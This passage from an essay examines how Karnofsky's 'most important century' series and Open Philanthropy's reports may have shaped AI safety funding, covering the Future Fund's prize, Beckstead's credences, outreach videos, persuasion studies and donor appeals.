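Karnofsky advised Tuna and Moskovitz, so they could hear his argument without reading his blog. Other funders had to find it another way, and few seem to have said publicly what persuaded them. The best record comes from the Future Fund, the grantmaker backed by FTX. In September 2022 its head, Nick Beckstead, published his probabilities about AI and named the work he had drawn on.

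### How many people came across the argument?

People could also hear about the series outside Cold Takes. On its website, 80,000 Hours presented it in *This could be the most important century*, starting with Karnofsky's claim that no coherent picture of the future is dull. Ezra Klein's interview took the argument to The New York Times' podcast audience. The Dwarkesh Podcast interview of January 2023 had about 7,600 YouTube views, according to an undated copy of its details on Glasp, a site where people save highlights. That count leaves out anyone who listened on a podcast app. For finding donors, the size of this small audience matters less than who is in it, since one billionaire could give more than all the other viewers combined.

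The most elaborate version of the argument is Rational Animations' *Everything might change forever this century (or we'll go extinct)* (2022), an animated film more than half an hour long. Its makers say they based it on the series, and list the series and Cotra's report as the two most important sources. Matthew Barnett wrote most of the script, Cotra contributed several paragraphs, and Karnofsky reviewed it and suggested changes. Robert Miles, who has a YouTube channel about AI safety, narrated the film.

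Barnett began with a book in which Isaac Asimov catalogued inventions and discoveries since 4 million BC. Of its 694 pages, 553 cover the period since 1500. To explain why accelerating growth is hard to anticipate, Barnett imagined a pile of gold that starts the day as a single piece. It doubles after 12 hours, again after another 6, again after another 3, and so on. The waits add up to

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + ... = 24 hours

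so the pile becomes infinitely large at midnight. At half past ten in the evening it has only 16 pieces, and someone watching would have little idea of what was coming. After this come Karnofsky's duplicator and about seven and a half minutes on Cotra's forecast. A donor who watched the film would have met the essays and one of the reports together, and could hardly say afterwards which of them had been persuasive.

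The available figures cover the whole channel and don't include a separate view count for the film. In August 2026, the channel had 470,000 subscribers and 34.2 million views across 118 videos, an average of about 290,000 each, according to OutlierKit's *Rational Animations YouTube channel analysis*. One video, about a mathematical simulation called the Game of Life, has 5.5 million views, and the average without it is about 245,000. The film may have had many more or far fewer views than that.

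Karnofsky's own organisation, Open Philanthropy, paid for part of this audience. It first supported the channel in November 2021, about two months after the last of the essays, and later recommended another $1 million towards the cost of animation. It classed the grant as building the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks. The Future Fund gave the channel $400,000, according to *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (2025), which tries to compare how much AI safety videos achieve for their cost. The channel put its total spending and grants at about $4.4 million. The film is therefore good evidence that funders who already accepted the argument wanted other people to hear it, but much weaker evidence that the argument was spreading by itself.

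Viewers' reactions were mixed. One said that without the film they would have read the series months later or not at all. But they had put off reading it because they expected to find it unconvincing, and the film confirmed this. They thought it skipped over how governments would react and how limited physical resources might slow things down. This viewer was already worried about AI safety and looking for a job in the field. Another viewer had lost track of the point about halfway through.

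The unconvinced viewer also asked what anyone should do differently if this turned out to be only the 17th most important century. Someone replied that it affects when donors should give. If this century matters more than later ones, they should spend their money now instead of investing it for their successors to spend. Suppose a foundation can earn 5% a year after inflation. In a hundred years, each dollar it invests becomes

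1.05¹⁰⁰ ≈ $131

so it should give the dollar away now only if that does more good than $131 would do in a century's time. The series gives donors a reason to think so. The objection to this was that nobody can know how much money each century will need, so the ranking of centuries doesn't settle how much to save. Even if that is right, this is one of the few ways in which the literal claim about the century, as opposed to the claim that AI is dangerous, could change what a donor does.

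Very few people who watch a video go on to read anything. Open Philanthropy sponsored a film on a related subject by Kurzgesagt, a popular science channel. At the time of one count, the film had 4.2 million views, and 3,134 viewers, or about 0.07%, had clicked through to an article by 80,000 Hours. At the same rate, a film with 290,000 views would send about 200 people to the series. An assessment of 80,000 Hours' own videos valued an hour of watching at between 1/300 and 1/3 of an hour spent reading its website.

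### What else draws people in?

Open Philanthropy had some idea of how much written work mattered before Karnofsky wrote the series. Between September and November 2020, it asked about 200 people, most of them involved or interested in longtermist work, what had helped them have more impact. Eli Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* reports that, of the credit divided among the 34 organisations, pieces of writing and groups listed in the survey, organisations received 60–70%, and books, blog posts and other content received 20–30%. When a separate question let people credit conversations with particular individuals, those conversations received about 30% and written content only about 15%.

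The works of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer were among the most influential items on the list, and Rose noted that one author's writing could matter as much as a whole organisation. 80,000 Hours was also in the top group, which makes its decision to promote the series more significant than it would seem from the page alone.

None of this measures the effect of the series, which did not exist yet. Rose thought most of the influences people reported dated from 2015 to 2018. The survey was also by invitation and mostly reached people who had stayed in the field, so it missed people whom the same books had put off. It asked about people's impact in general, which for most of them meant their careers, not donations prompted by an essay. The results do make it plausible that an unusually good set of essays could bring people into the field, though less often than organisations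 and personal contacts do.

Videos by a familiar presenter may work in a similar way. For the 2025 comparison, one of the people behind it asked roughly 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers, and everyone mentioned Robert Miles first. Three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. Miles narrated the film, but these three were talking about his own channel, and it had influenced their choice of job rather than any donations.

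*What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling* describes a small pilot study of how people outside the movement responded to introductions to AI safety. About 28 researchers, chosen at random from authors at three leading machine-learning conferences in 2021, read or watched a set of introductions and rated how much they liked each one, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. The set included Cotra's guest post in Karnofsky's series, on why alignment could be hard with modern methods, and the first 37 minutes of a talk in which Carlsmith presented his report on power-seeking AI.

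Cotra's essay came second to last overall, and Carlsmith's talk came last. The researchers preferred technical pieces by people in their own field, and several complained about philosophical or speculative arguments. The people running the study admired both pieces and knew that others in the effective altruism community did too, so they concluded that pieces popular in the community may not appeal to outsiders.

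This evidence suggests that researchers slightly prefer a short essay to a talk based on a report, though they rated neither highly. But the sample was tiny, everybody saw the material in the same order, and people can like an argument without being influenced by it. A reader of the results also pointed out that Cotra and Carlsmith were the most direct about the danger of human extinction. A gentler piece might get higher ratings because readers have less to accept. The study included no donors and none of Karnofsky's own essays.

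Counting readers of the essays and the reports would not help much in measuring their influence on other funders either. Carlsmith's team never expected many people to read the reports in full, but a report could still affect a lot of funding if one of those few readers ran a large fund.

### The Future Fund's prize

Beckstead, who ran the Future Fund, offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that would improve the fund's beliefs about AI. He thought it quite possible that the whole subject was "a misguided sideshow", that the fund should concentrate on it even more, or that the fund was working on the wrong parts of the problem, and he strongly suspected that at least one of these was true. Finding out would change how the fund spent hundreds of millions of dollars.

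He therefore stated three credences and said how far somebody would have to move each of them to win a prize.

| Claim | Beckstead's credence | To win $500,000, move it to | To win $1.5 million, move it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity goes extinct or loses most of its potential because it loses control of AI | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
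| AGI arrives by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | No prize offered |

He used "AGI" to mean a world in which a computer program can do any human job for $25 an hour or less, or in which AI changes the world about as much as that would. He said Karnofsky's PASTA would probably count, so their dates are roughly comparable.

Beckstead wanted large shifts because they would have clearer consequences for the fund's grants, but entrants didn't have to disagree with him. He offered $200,000 for a new standard reference on any of the three questions, and another $200,000 for a standard critique of his position, even if neither changed his numbers much. He also guaranteed at least six smaller prizes. To reassure people who doubted that a funder could judge its own critics fairly, he arranged for a panel of superforecasters, people with an excellent record at predicting events, to look for good entries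 the fund had overlooked.

Beckstead's examples of past work are the clearest sign of what he thought of the series. He said that Cotra's report on biological anchors, Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, Karnofsky's series, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and a 2008 paper by Yudkowsky would each have won the prize for a standard reference. He ranked the essays equally with the two reports, but he didn't say they had influenced him more. He also listed a 2012 piece by Karnofsky among the critiques that might have won. Karnofsky published his case against recommending the Singularity Institute that year.

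### What Beckstead credited

Beckstead explained his numbers in a section he wrote on his own behalf. On the 15%, he wrote that he was sympathetic to Carlsmith's analysis. He found the probabilities in it reasonable, thought the final figure perhaps a little low, and expected to change his mind if someone convinced him that the individual premises deserved much higher or lower ones. Carlsmith's revised estimate of more than 10%, divided by his 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI is feasible by 2070, gives

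0.10 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 15%

as a minimum. This may be a coincidence, since Carlsmith did not say how his view of each premise had changed, and Beckstead did not describe any such calculation. But it shows how close the two men were by September 2022. None of this could have come from the 2021 essays, which give no probability of catastrophe.

Beckstead combined several lines of reasoning to estimate when AGI would arrive. He thought computers would eventually be able to do whatever brains do, and named Carlsmith's report on the brain as the best reference. A simple forecast from past effort gives AGI a real chance within twenty years, and he preferred Davidson's version, which gives 8% by 2036. He was almost completely uncertain about how much computation AGI would take, so he gave roughly equal probability to every tenfold step from the computation used by a brain up to a few steps short of that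 used by evolution. He noted that Cotra had studied the question in much more depth and reached a similar conclusion. Recent progress in deep learning had impressed him enough that he couldn't rule out AGI within five or ten years.

He also expected better hardware and algorithms to keep helping for some decades, and was less sure about the later part of the century. So he made AGI about twice as likely to arrive in a year near the start of the period as in one near the end. This is enough to connect two of his figures. Suppose that the chance of AGI arriving in any particular year, as judged in September 2022, falls steadily from 1.04% to 0.52% by 2100. The average is 0.78%, and

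0.78% × 77.3 years ≈ 60%

For the years before 2043, the average is about 0.97%, and

0.97% × 20.3 years ≈ 20%

The same line gives about 13% by 2036 and a little over a third by 2060. Karnofsky had put the chance of transformative AI at about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. If Beckstead had taken his dates from the series, they should have been earlier. He said he trusted the general shape of his forecast more than any explanation of where it came from. He also said his probabilities were fair betting odds rather than the output of a published model.

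At the end of this explanation, Beckstead in effect apologised for citing Open Philanthropy so heavily, saying that it had done great work and that he was familiar with it. He then recommended a piece by Karnofsky "which brings a lot of this work—and other work—together". He cited a report for each of his specific reasons and offered Karnofsky's piece to readers who wanted the whole picture. Karnofsky had wanted the series to serve almost exactly this purpose.

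The Future Fund may also have taken some of its vocabulary from the essays. On its website, the fund explained its interest in AI by saying that advanced AI could automate "the process of scientific and technological discovery" and make the economy grow by well over 10% a year. This closely resembles the idea, and even the name, of PASTA. But the passage's references include Davidson's growth report and the 2017 paper by Aghion and colleagues, and Karnofsky was not the first to imagine machines that do science.

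Beckstead should not be counted as a donor whom the series converted. He was helping to shape Open Philanthropy's research before the essays came out, having prompted Davidson to write the report on past effort. He also wrote that he had long believed that computers would match brains and that a simple forecast gives AGI a real chance within twenty years. On those two points, even the reports seem to have only stated better what he already thought. Carlsmith's premises more likely influenced him, since he said that changing them would probably change his answer.

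His advice to entrants supports the same conclusion. He liked arguments that people can summarise cleanly, with explicit premises and probabilities, such as Carlsmith's report. But he also said that he would rather give the $200,000 prize to a brief, persuasive argument than to something as long as the works on his list. The fund did not plan to read every entry. Beckstead expected the winner of a large prize to attract a lot of favourable attention, or to be recommended by people the fund trusted, before anyone there engaged with it seriously. A process like that favours essays that many people read and discuss, even when the funder prefers explicit premises.

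Beckstead also said in a footnote that the credences were his own and might not match those of his team or the fund's donors. The money came from people who had grown rich through FTX, and the announcement doesn't include their reasons for wanting to spend it on AI. His credences are therefore evidence about the views of a grantmaker, the role Karnofsky had with Tuna and Moskovitz, rather than the views of the donors.

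The competition was supposed to run until 23 December, but in November FTX filed for bankruptcy and the Future Fund's team resigned. Beckstead, now writing only for himself, added a note that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid. Commenters on the announcement had argued about whether Davidson's reviewers really endorsed his work, but they never found out whether a better critique would have changed where the fund's money went.

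### Other funders and individual donors

There is no known first-hand statement in which Longview Philanthropy, Founders Pledge or the Survival and Flourishing Fund credits the essays or the reports with a decision to fund AI safety, though all three might have been expected to mention the series. Longview advises wealthy people on where to give, and Founders Pledge does the same for entrepreneurs who have promised part of their proceeds to charity. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money that comes mostly from Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who created Skype.

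This is weak evidence about whether their staff or clients read Karnofsky. An adviser has no particular reason to announce which article convinced a client, and a donor who heard the argument from an adviser may not know that it started as an essay. Tallinn, however, was funding work on the dangers of AI years before 2021, so the series could not have prompted him to start, though it might have encouraged him to continue.

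Individual donors sometimes explain their giving in much more detail. One posted his reasoning in November 2024. He had leaned towards longtermism and worried about existential risk for more than a decade, but had never given money directly to reduce it. Animal welfare mattered more to him emotionally, and he disliked how people talked about human extinction as if no other creatures existed. He had given to global priorities research partly to avoid thinking about the question himself.

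By his account, the main change was that he noticed he had been letting this distaste overrule his beliefs. His estimate of the danger had not really gone up, but the threat from AI had become "more visceral" over the previous few years, and he now thought AI was the most likely cause of his own death. He decided to support organisations that push governments to slow AI down or pause it, because he doubted that technical research would be finished in time.

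He credits neither the essays nor the reports. He says that he ranks AI as the biggest existential risk for essentially the same reasons as most people who do so. When he argues that governments must not wait, he cites the forecasting site Metaculus, surveys of experts, and Dario Amodei's view that human-level AI could be one or two years away. By then many sources gave early dates for human-level AI, so he did not need Cotra's. Karnofsky may have helped to popularize the reasons most people give, but nothing in the donor's account shows it.

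This donor attaches a credence to most of his claims, and he built a model to compare giving to research with giving to policy. The model treats a donation like a vote, which matters only if it decides the result. His middle guess was that making AI safe would cost about $100 billion and that the world would spend only about $1 billion. If he had been sure of both figures, another dollar for research would have achieved nothing. But he was very unsure of them, so there was some chance that spending would fall just short of what was needed and another dollar would decide the result. In the model, giving to policy came out about three times as effective as giving to research.

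He admits, though, that he chose policy before he built the model. If the results hadn't supported that choice, he would have adjusted the model, and he would have changed his mind only if no reasonable version supported policy.

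## Why might an essay persuade donors more than a technical report?

Nobody seems to have tested this directly by randomly giving some wealthy donors Karnofsky's essays and others the reports, then recording what each group funded. The essays might do better for four reasons: they are easier to read, they join the reports into one argument, they address the suspicion that the idea is too strange to be true, and their author was directing large sums of money based on it. Studies of other people and messages provide some evidence about these reasons, but not all of it favours the essays.

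### Easier to read

A report can't directly persuade a donor who never reads it, and Moskovitz has said that he lacked the time even to develop his own side of arguments about AI. But someone can find a piece easy to read without agreeing with it. In *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, a small study of machine-learning researchers by Vael Gates and Collin Burns, Cotra's guest essay and Carlsmith's talk came last. The researchers liked her essay more than his talk and found it more informative, but agreed with both about equally little. If donors react the same way, they will like a readable essay more than a report but won't agree with it any more.

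The ratings are too rough for anyone to rely on small differences. On a scale from 1 to 7, the researchers gave the piece they liked most an average of 5.7 and the next one 5.4. Each average had a standard error of 0.2, a measure of how far chance might have moved it. The standard error of the gap between them is therefore

√(0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.28

which is nearly as large as the gap itself. A reader of the study calculated that a gap this big would appear about 29% of the time even if researchers in general liked the two pieces equally.

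The researchers most liked a set of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, who also works in machine learning. The posts barely mention the problem of giving AI the right goals, and one reader who commented on the study guessed that a typical researcher would enjoy them and carry on as before. The researchers could also see who had written each piece. Another commenter suspected that people call an argument deep when it comes from someone they respect and "speculative" when it comes from a stranger. He or she suggested repeating the study with the authors' names swapped. If the suspicion is right, Karnofsky's name may have influenced donors more than his prose.

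A fundraising experiment suggests that technical evidence can appeal to the people who give most. The economists Dean Karlan and Daniel Wood varied the letters that an American charity posted to its donors. The letters included a story about someone the charity had helped, and some also described scientific evidence that its programme worked. Among frequent donors, the evidence increased giving by those who had previously made larger gifts and reduced it among those who had made smaller ones. Infrequent donors did not respond to the evidence, perhaps because fewer of them read the letters, according to *Donor Response to Aid Effectiveness in a Direct Mail Fundraising Experiment*, by the poverty research centre J-PAL. Karlan and Wood think larger donors care more about what their money achieves, while analysis may distract smaller donors from the emotional story that usually prompts them to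 give.

The experiment mainly suggests that a big donor might not want the analysis removed, which counts against the view that donors need an essay because reports are too technical. But a large donor to a mailing campaign is very different from a billionaire with a foundation, and a few lines of evidence in a letter are very different from Cotra's 169-page report. The charity could also point to measured results, which nobody can do for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Karnofsky's essays are also full of analysis, so the experiment doesn't clearly favour the reports over them.

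### Joining the pieces

Suppose that a donor needs four long reports to follow the whole argument, and that one interested donor in five would finish any particular report. If finishing one made no difference to the chance of finishing another, the share who finished all four would be

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016

or about one in 600. If one in five finished the essays instead, 125 times as many donors would reach the end of the argument. In reality, a person who gets through one report is much more likely to read the next, so the advantage is smaller than this. It is still probably the clearest advantage the essays have, and Beckstead recommended Karnofsky's writing for this purpose after citing the individual reports. None of the experiments tests it.

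What the essays join together is not quite what a donor needs, though. In simplified form, the value of a grant that reduces the risk of a catastrophe is

value = p × r × V

where p is the chance of the catastrophe, r is the share of that chance that the grant removes, and V is how much there is to lose. Karnofsky's series is mostly about V, since it argues that people alive now could affect everything that follows. Carlsmith's report gives a figure for p, which Karnofsky left out. Neither the essays nor the reports estimate r, so a donor who accepted all of them would still have no way to compare a particular AI grant with a delivery of bed nets.

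This gap may hold donors back more than doubts about the argument. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that one of the most common reasons donors cite for not donating more is that they aren't confident they can find outstanding opportunities. These donors were talking to an organisation that offers to find opportunities for them, so they may be unusually likely to cite this one. Still, an essay about the next century is little help to someone who already wants to give but doesn't know where.

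### Too strange to take seriously

Ezra Klein was a highly sympathetic host, but he still introduced Karnofsky to his listeners as someone with very strange ideas. According to the New York Times transcript, Klein had been influenced by effective altruism for five or six years and had given a lot of his own money through GiveWell. He warned the audience that the episode was "not our normal fare" and asked them to treat it as an exercise in "worldview diversification", the practice of keeping several pictures of the world in mind, including outlandish ones, and letting each guide some of what you do.

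That lets a listener consider the argument without believing it. It is even more useful to a donor, who can put part of their budget into AI safety while doubting that the danger is real. Tuna was in roughly this position for years, paying for the work before she felt its urgency. So an essay could affect spending just by making AI safety respectable enough to receive part of a donor's budget.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) provides some evidence about how people react to the argument when they first hear it. The paper reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spent about 13 minutes explaining why he thinks sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned and challenged him for about 35 minutes, and the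 audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same anonymous questions before and after.

The survey asked for the chance that AI causes extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, if companies develop it largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 stayed where they were. People who knew only a little about the subject moved most, and nine of these 15 raised their estimate while none lowered it. If a change in either direction were equally likely, the chance of nine rises out of nine would be

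(1/2)⁹ = 1/512

Of the ten people who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. By the same calculation, the chance that both changes would be decreases is 1/4, so this could easily be luck.

An hour of spoken argument therefore seems to have influenced newcomers, and an essay might do the same. But the survey is poor evidence that argument can overcome a feeling of strangeness. The newcomers' initial estimates were about as high as everyone else's, and the typical attendee already thought disaster about as likely as not. AI researchers gave a median answer of 5% to a similar question in an earlier survey. People who considered the idea silly probably didn't attend. The survey had no control group, so some people may have changed their estimates because they felt pressure to agree, or because they had spent an hour thinking about the question. Soares, who gave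 the talk, also helped write the study.

Survey respondents weren't asked for money either, and a change in belief may not lead to a change in giving. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two large experiments in which AI systems tried to persuade 14,779 people through conversation. They measured people's attitudes and their behaviour, including whether they signed real petitions or donated to charity. The conversations had sizeable effects on behaviour, but there was no evidence that these were correlated with the effects on attitudes. Making a small online donation after talking to an AI is very different from deciding how to spend a foundation's budget, but the result is still a reason not to assume that the essay people find most convincing raises the most money.

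### Months of argument

A tournament in 2022 tested whether longer and more careful argument can bring people's views closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects related to catastrophic risks. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how they forecast the risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats in four stages over four months. The institute rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate, which gave them a reason to argue well and to listen.

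The organisers hoped that the superforecasters' skill and the experts' knowledge would produce a consensus, but the two groups still disagreed after months of debate, according to *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Open Philanthropy later gave the institute a prize for this challenge to its views on AI.

The tournament's participants spent months on questions about AI risk and had money at stake in their answers. The usual explanations for scepticism, that sceptics haven't read the arguments or find them too weird to consider, therefore don't fit them very well. This suggests that a longer report would probably not persuade a sceptical donor, and there is no reason to think that a shorter essay would do better. Some disagreements come from what people consider likely before they hear any argument about AI, such as whether they expect the future to resemble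 the past.

A donor also can't yet settle the matter by checking whether the superforecasters or the experts forecast better. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had performed about equally well overall on the tournament's 38 short-term questions that had answers by mid-2025. Accuracy over three years may also be weak evidence of accuracy over the rest of the century.

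The tournament may understate how persuadable donors are, because its participants had two reasons to resist persuasion that a donor listening to a trusted adviser doesn't have. They had to defend their forecasts in front of rivals, which can make people stubborn, and the superforecasters among them get good results partly by distrusting dramatic predictions.

The argument has also become less strange over time. Berger and Oehlsen wrote in 2025 that Open Philanthropy's 2016 forecast of transformative AI "felt very bold at the time", but that some of its early views now seemed accurate or even conservative. If the essays' patient response to disbelief gave them an advantage, it was probably greatest in 2021 and 2022, before most people had used a system like ChatGPT.

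### An author who directs the money

Klein gave his listeners a reason to hear Karnofsky out by saying that he and his team "have to be pretty serious" about questions other people don't always take seriously, because Karnofsky is "actually giving away money". The interview also begins with GiveWell and bed nets, where Karnofsky insists on strong evidence, before turning to AI. He volunteered that Open Philanthropy had been looking for something better than GiveWell's top charities and had found it "surprisingly hard". Someone who hears him be this careful about malaria may well trust him more on a subject they can't check. Klein's trust in Karnofsky got the argument a large audience, though Klein himself still had trouble believing the predictions.

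Karnofsky's spending is good evidence that he was sincere, but much poorer evidence that he was right. An investor who is wrong loses their own money and usually finds out. Karnofsky was mostly recommending how to spend Tuna's and Moskovitz's money, and if no catastrophe occurs, a useless grant can look exactly like a successful one. Open Philanthropy also paid for the reports and used them, so its money backed them as well as the essays. The essays differed from the reports in that donors had heard of Karnofsky and he was in charge of Open Philanthropy.

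How much a funder's argument should change a donor's mind depends on how likely the funder would be to make it if the claim were false. Suppose a donor gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9. If a funder would argue publicly for the claim 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false, the argument multiplies the odds by 80/20 = 4. The odds become 4 to 9, or about 31%. But a funder that has built a large programme on the claim might defend it 60% of the time if it is false. The argument then multiplies the odds by only 80/60, which raises the donor's estimate to about 13%.

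The donor should also avoid counting the same endorsement twice. The 80,000 Hours podcast gave Karnofsky hours of friendly attention, but Wiblin and Harris (2023) told listeners in *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* that Open Philanthropy was the charity's largest funder. If several organisations recommend the argument and one grantmaker funds most of them, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

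### Karnofsky and Anthropic

Karnofsky has a more personal conflict of interest, because his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president of Anthropic. This conflict matters most when he discusses what to do about AI. In the 2023 interview, he described four things that could reduce the risk: alignment research, standards for monitoring dangerous systems, better information security, and a successful AI company that is also careful. Before defending the last of these, he reminded listeners of his marriage and told them to "take that for what it's worth".

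He argued that such a company could fund safety research from its earnings, influence government regulation of AI, and use the first very powerful systems to make later ones safer. He also said that an AI company could do a great deal of harm by pushing ahead and giving everybody less time to prepare, and that he was not telling people to start one. Wiblin and Harris also mentioned the marriage in their introduction, and noted that it gave him a close view of recent events as well as a conflict of interest.

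These disclosures are clear, but a donor still has to judge how much to discount Karnofsky's claims. Separating the claims by whom they benefit helps. The claim that a careful company should be among the leaders directly favours Anthropic, so it deserves the largest discount. The claim that AI will transform the economy also favours the company, by making its shares look more valuable. The claim that AI is dangerous could hurt or help the company, since it might lead to costly regulation or attract customers to a company known for caution. The conflict of interest can't explain why Karnofsky first took the danger seriously, because Open Philanthropy made AI a major priority in 2016 and Anthropic was founded in 2021. It could have affected which solutions he preferred after that.

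The reports have an advantage over the essays because donors have to take less on trust. A donor who doesn't trust Karnofsky can hire an economist to check Davidson's equations, or read Vollrath's reasons for rejecting the conclusion. The reports still aren't independent, since Karnofsky's organisation paid for them. Essays and reports are also harder to compare because readers may believe a simple claim partly on the strength of the long technical report Karnofsky links to, even if they never open it.

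### Asking other donors to join

In 2025 Open Philanthropy published three essays that, unlike Karnofsky's, did not base their case on this being the most important century. According to an Open Philanthropy newsletter (2025), Berger wrote the first two with Emily Oehlsen, the organisation's president, and the third with Liz Givens, its director of partnerships.

In *Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety*, Berger and Oehlsen begin with technology's benefits and argue that safety is part of progress. One reason they give is that a serious accident can turn the public against a technology for decades, as happened with nuclear power. They then argue that markets will spend too little on AI safety. Suppose a precaution costs a company $10 million and prevents $100 million of expected harm, of which only $2 million would fall on the company. The company saves money by skipping it, but society loses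 $90 million. Competition between AI companies adds to the problem, and governments have been slow to correct it.

Someone can accept this argument while thinking a catastrophe is unlikely. Berger and Oehlsen expect the median outcome from AI to be positive, probably very positive. They concentrate on the dangers because the worst cases are so bad and because their spending is tiny compared with the rest of the industry's. This case is less exciting than Karnofsky's, but a donor has to believe much less to accept it.

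The third essay, Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2 October 2025), is a direct appeal for money. Berger and Givens give four reasons for other donors to fund AI safety. First, Good Ventures turns down some promising grants. Conservative AI policy groups, for example, may not suit it. Second, policy groups gain credibility from funders who share their politics or region. Third, new donors might notice opportunities that Open Philanthropy has missed. Fourth, AI safety receives little money for the size of the risk. Berger and Givens estimate that philanthropists spent $9 billion to $15 billion on climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they spent on AI safety in 2024, which implies roughly $450 million to $750 million for the latter.

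They conclude that they can usually find opportunities for outside donors that are two to five times as cost-effective as the next AI safety grant Good Ventures would make. They don't show how they calculated this. Part of the advantage comes from grantees who want less than half of their money from any one source. For such a group, $1 from a new donor lets it accept almost $1 more from Good Ventures. But if Good Ventures would otherwise have spent that money on another AI safety grant, moving it adds only the difference in value between the two grants.

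In their appeal, Berger and Givens want new donors to correct their blind spots, and they concede that Open Philanthropy was slow to expand its technical safety grants. But they also offer to assemble a list of grants for anyone giving at least $250,000 a year. This is in tension with their aim, because a donor who simply follows the list adds money but not a second opinion. To their credit, they also direct readers to Longview Philanthropy and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which choose grants independently.

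Berger and Givens, unlike Karnofsky, describe what past grants achieved. Their examples include a test of AI systems' hacking abilities that developers now use before release, and a training programme which reports that 80% of its alumni work in AI safety and security. These examples give donors some results to judge, although they don't measure how far a grant reduces the risk of catastrophe.

By then the partnerships team was advising more than 20 individual donors who gave significant amounts to AI safety. Each probably gave far less than Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy had noted on an earlier page inviting grant applications that each of the other AI philanthropists it advised gave far less to the field than it did, and that they were typically interested in only a narrow subset of its recommendations.

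The total from outside donors is much larger, but most of it went to causes other than AI. When Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, it said that it had directed over $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024 and over $200 million so far in 2025, across all causes. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside donors had given more than $300 million over the two years, mostly to global health. One fund, for reducing lead poisoning, raised over $125 million from a dozen partners, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name*. The October appeal can't have caused much of the 2025 total either, since it came out only weeks before the announcement.

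For most of its history, the organisation had worked mainly as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures". When it changed its name, it began turning its programmes into funds that several donors can join, according to its press release. Donors who join a fund leave the choice of grants to the staff and don't have to read the essays or the reports.
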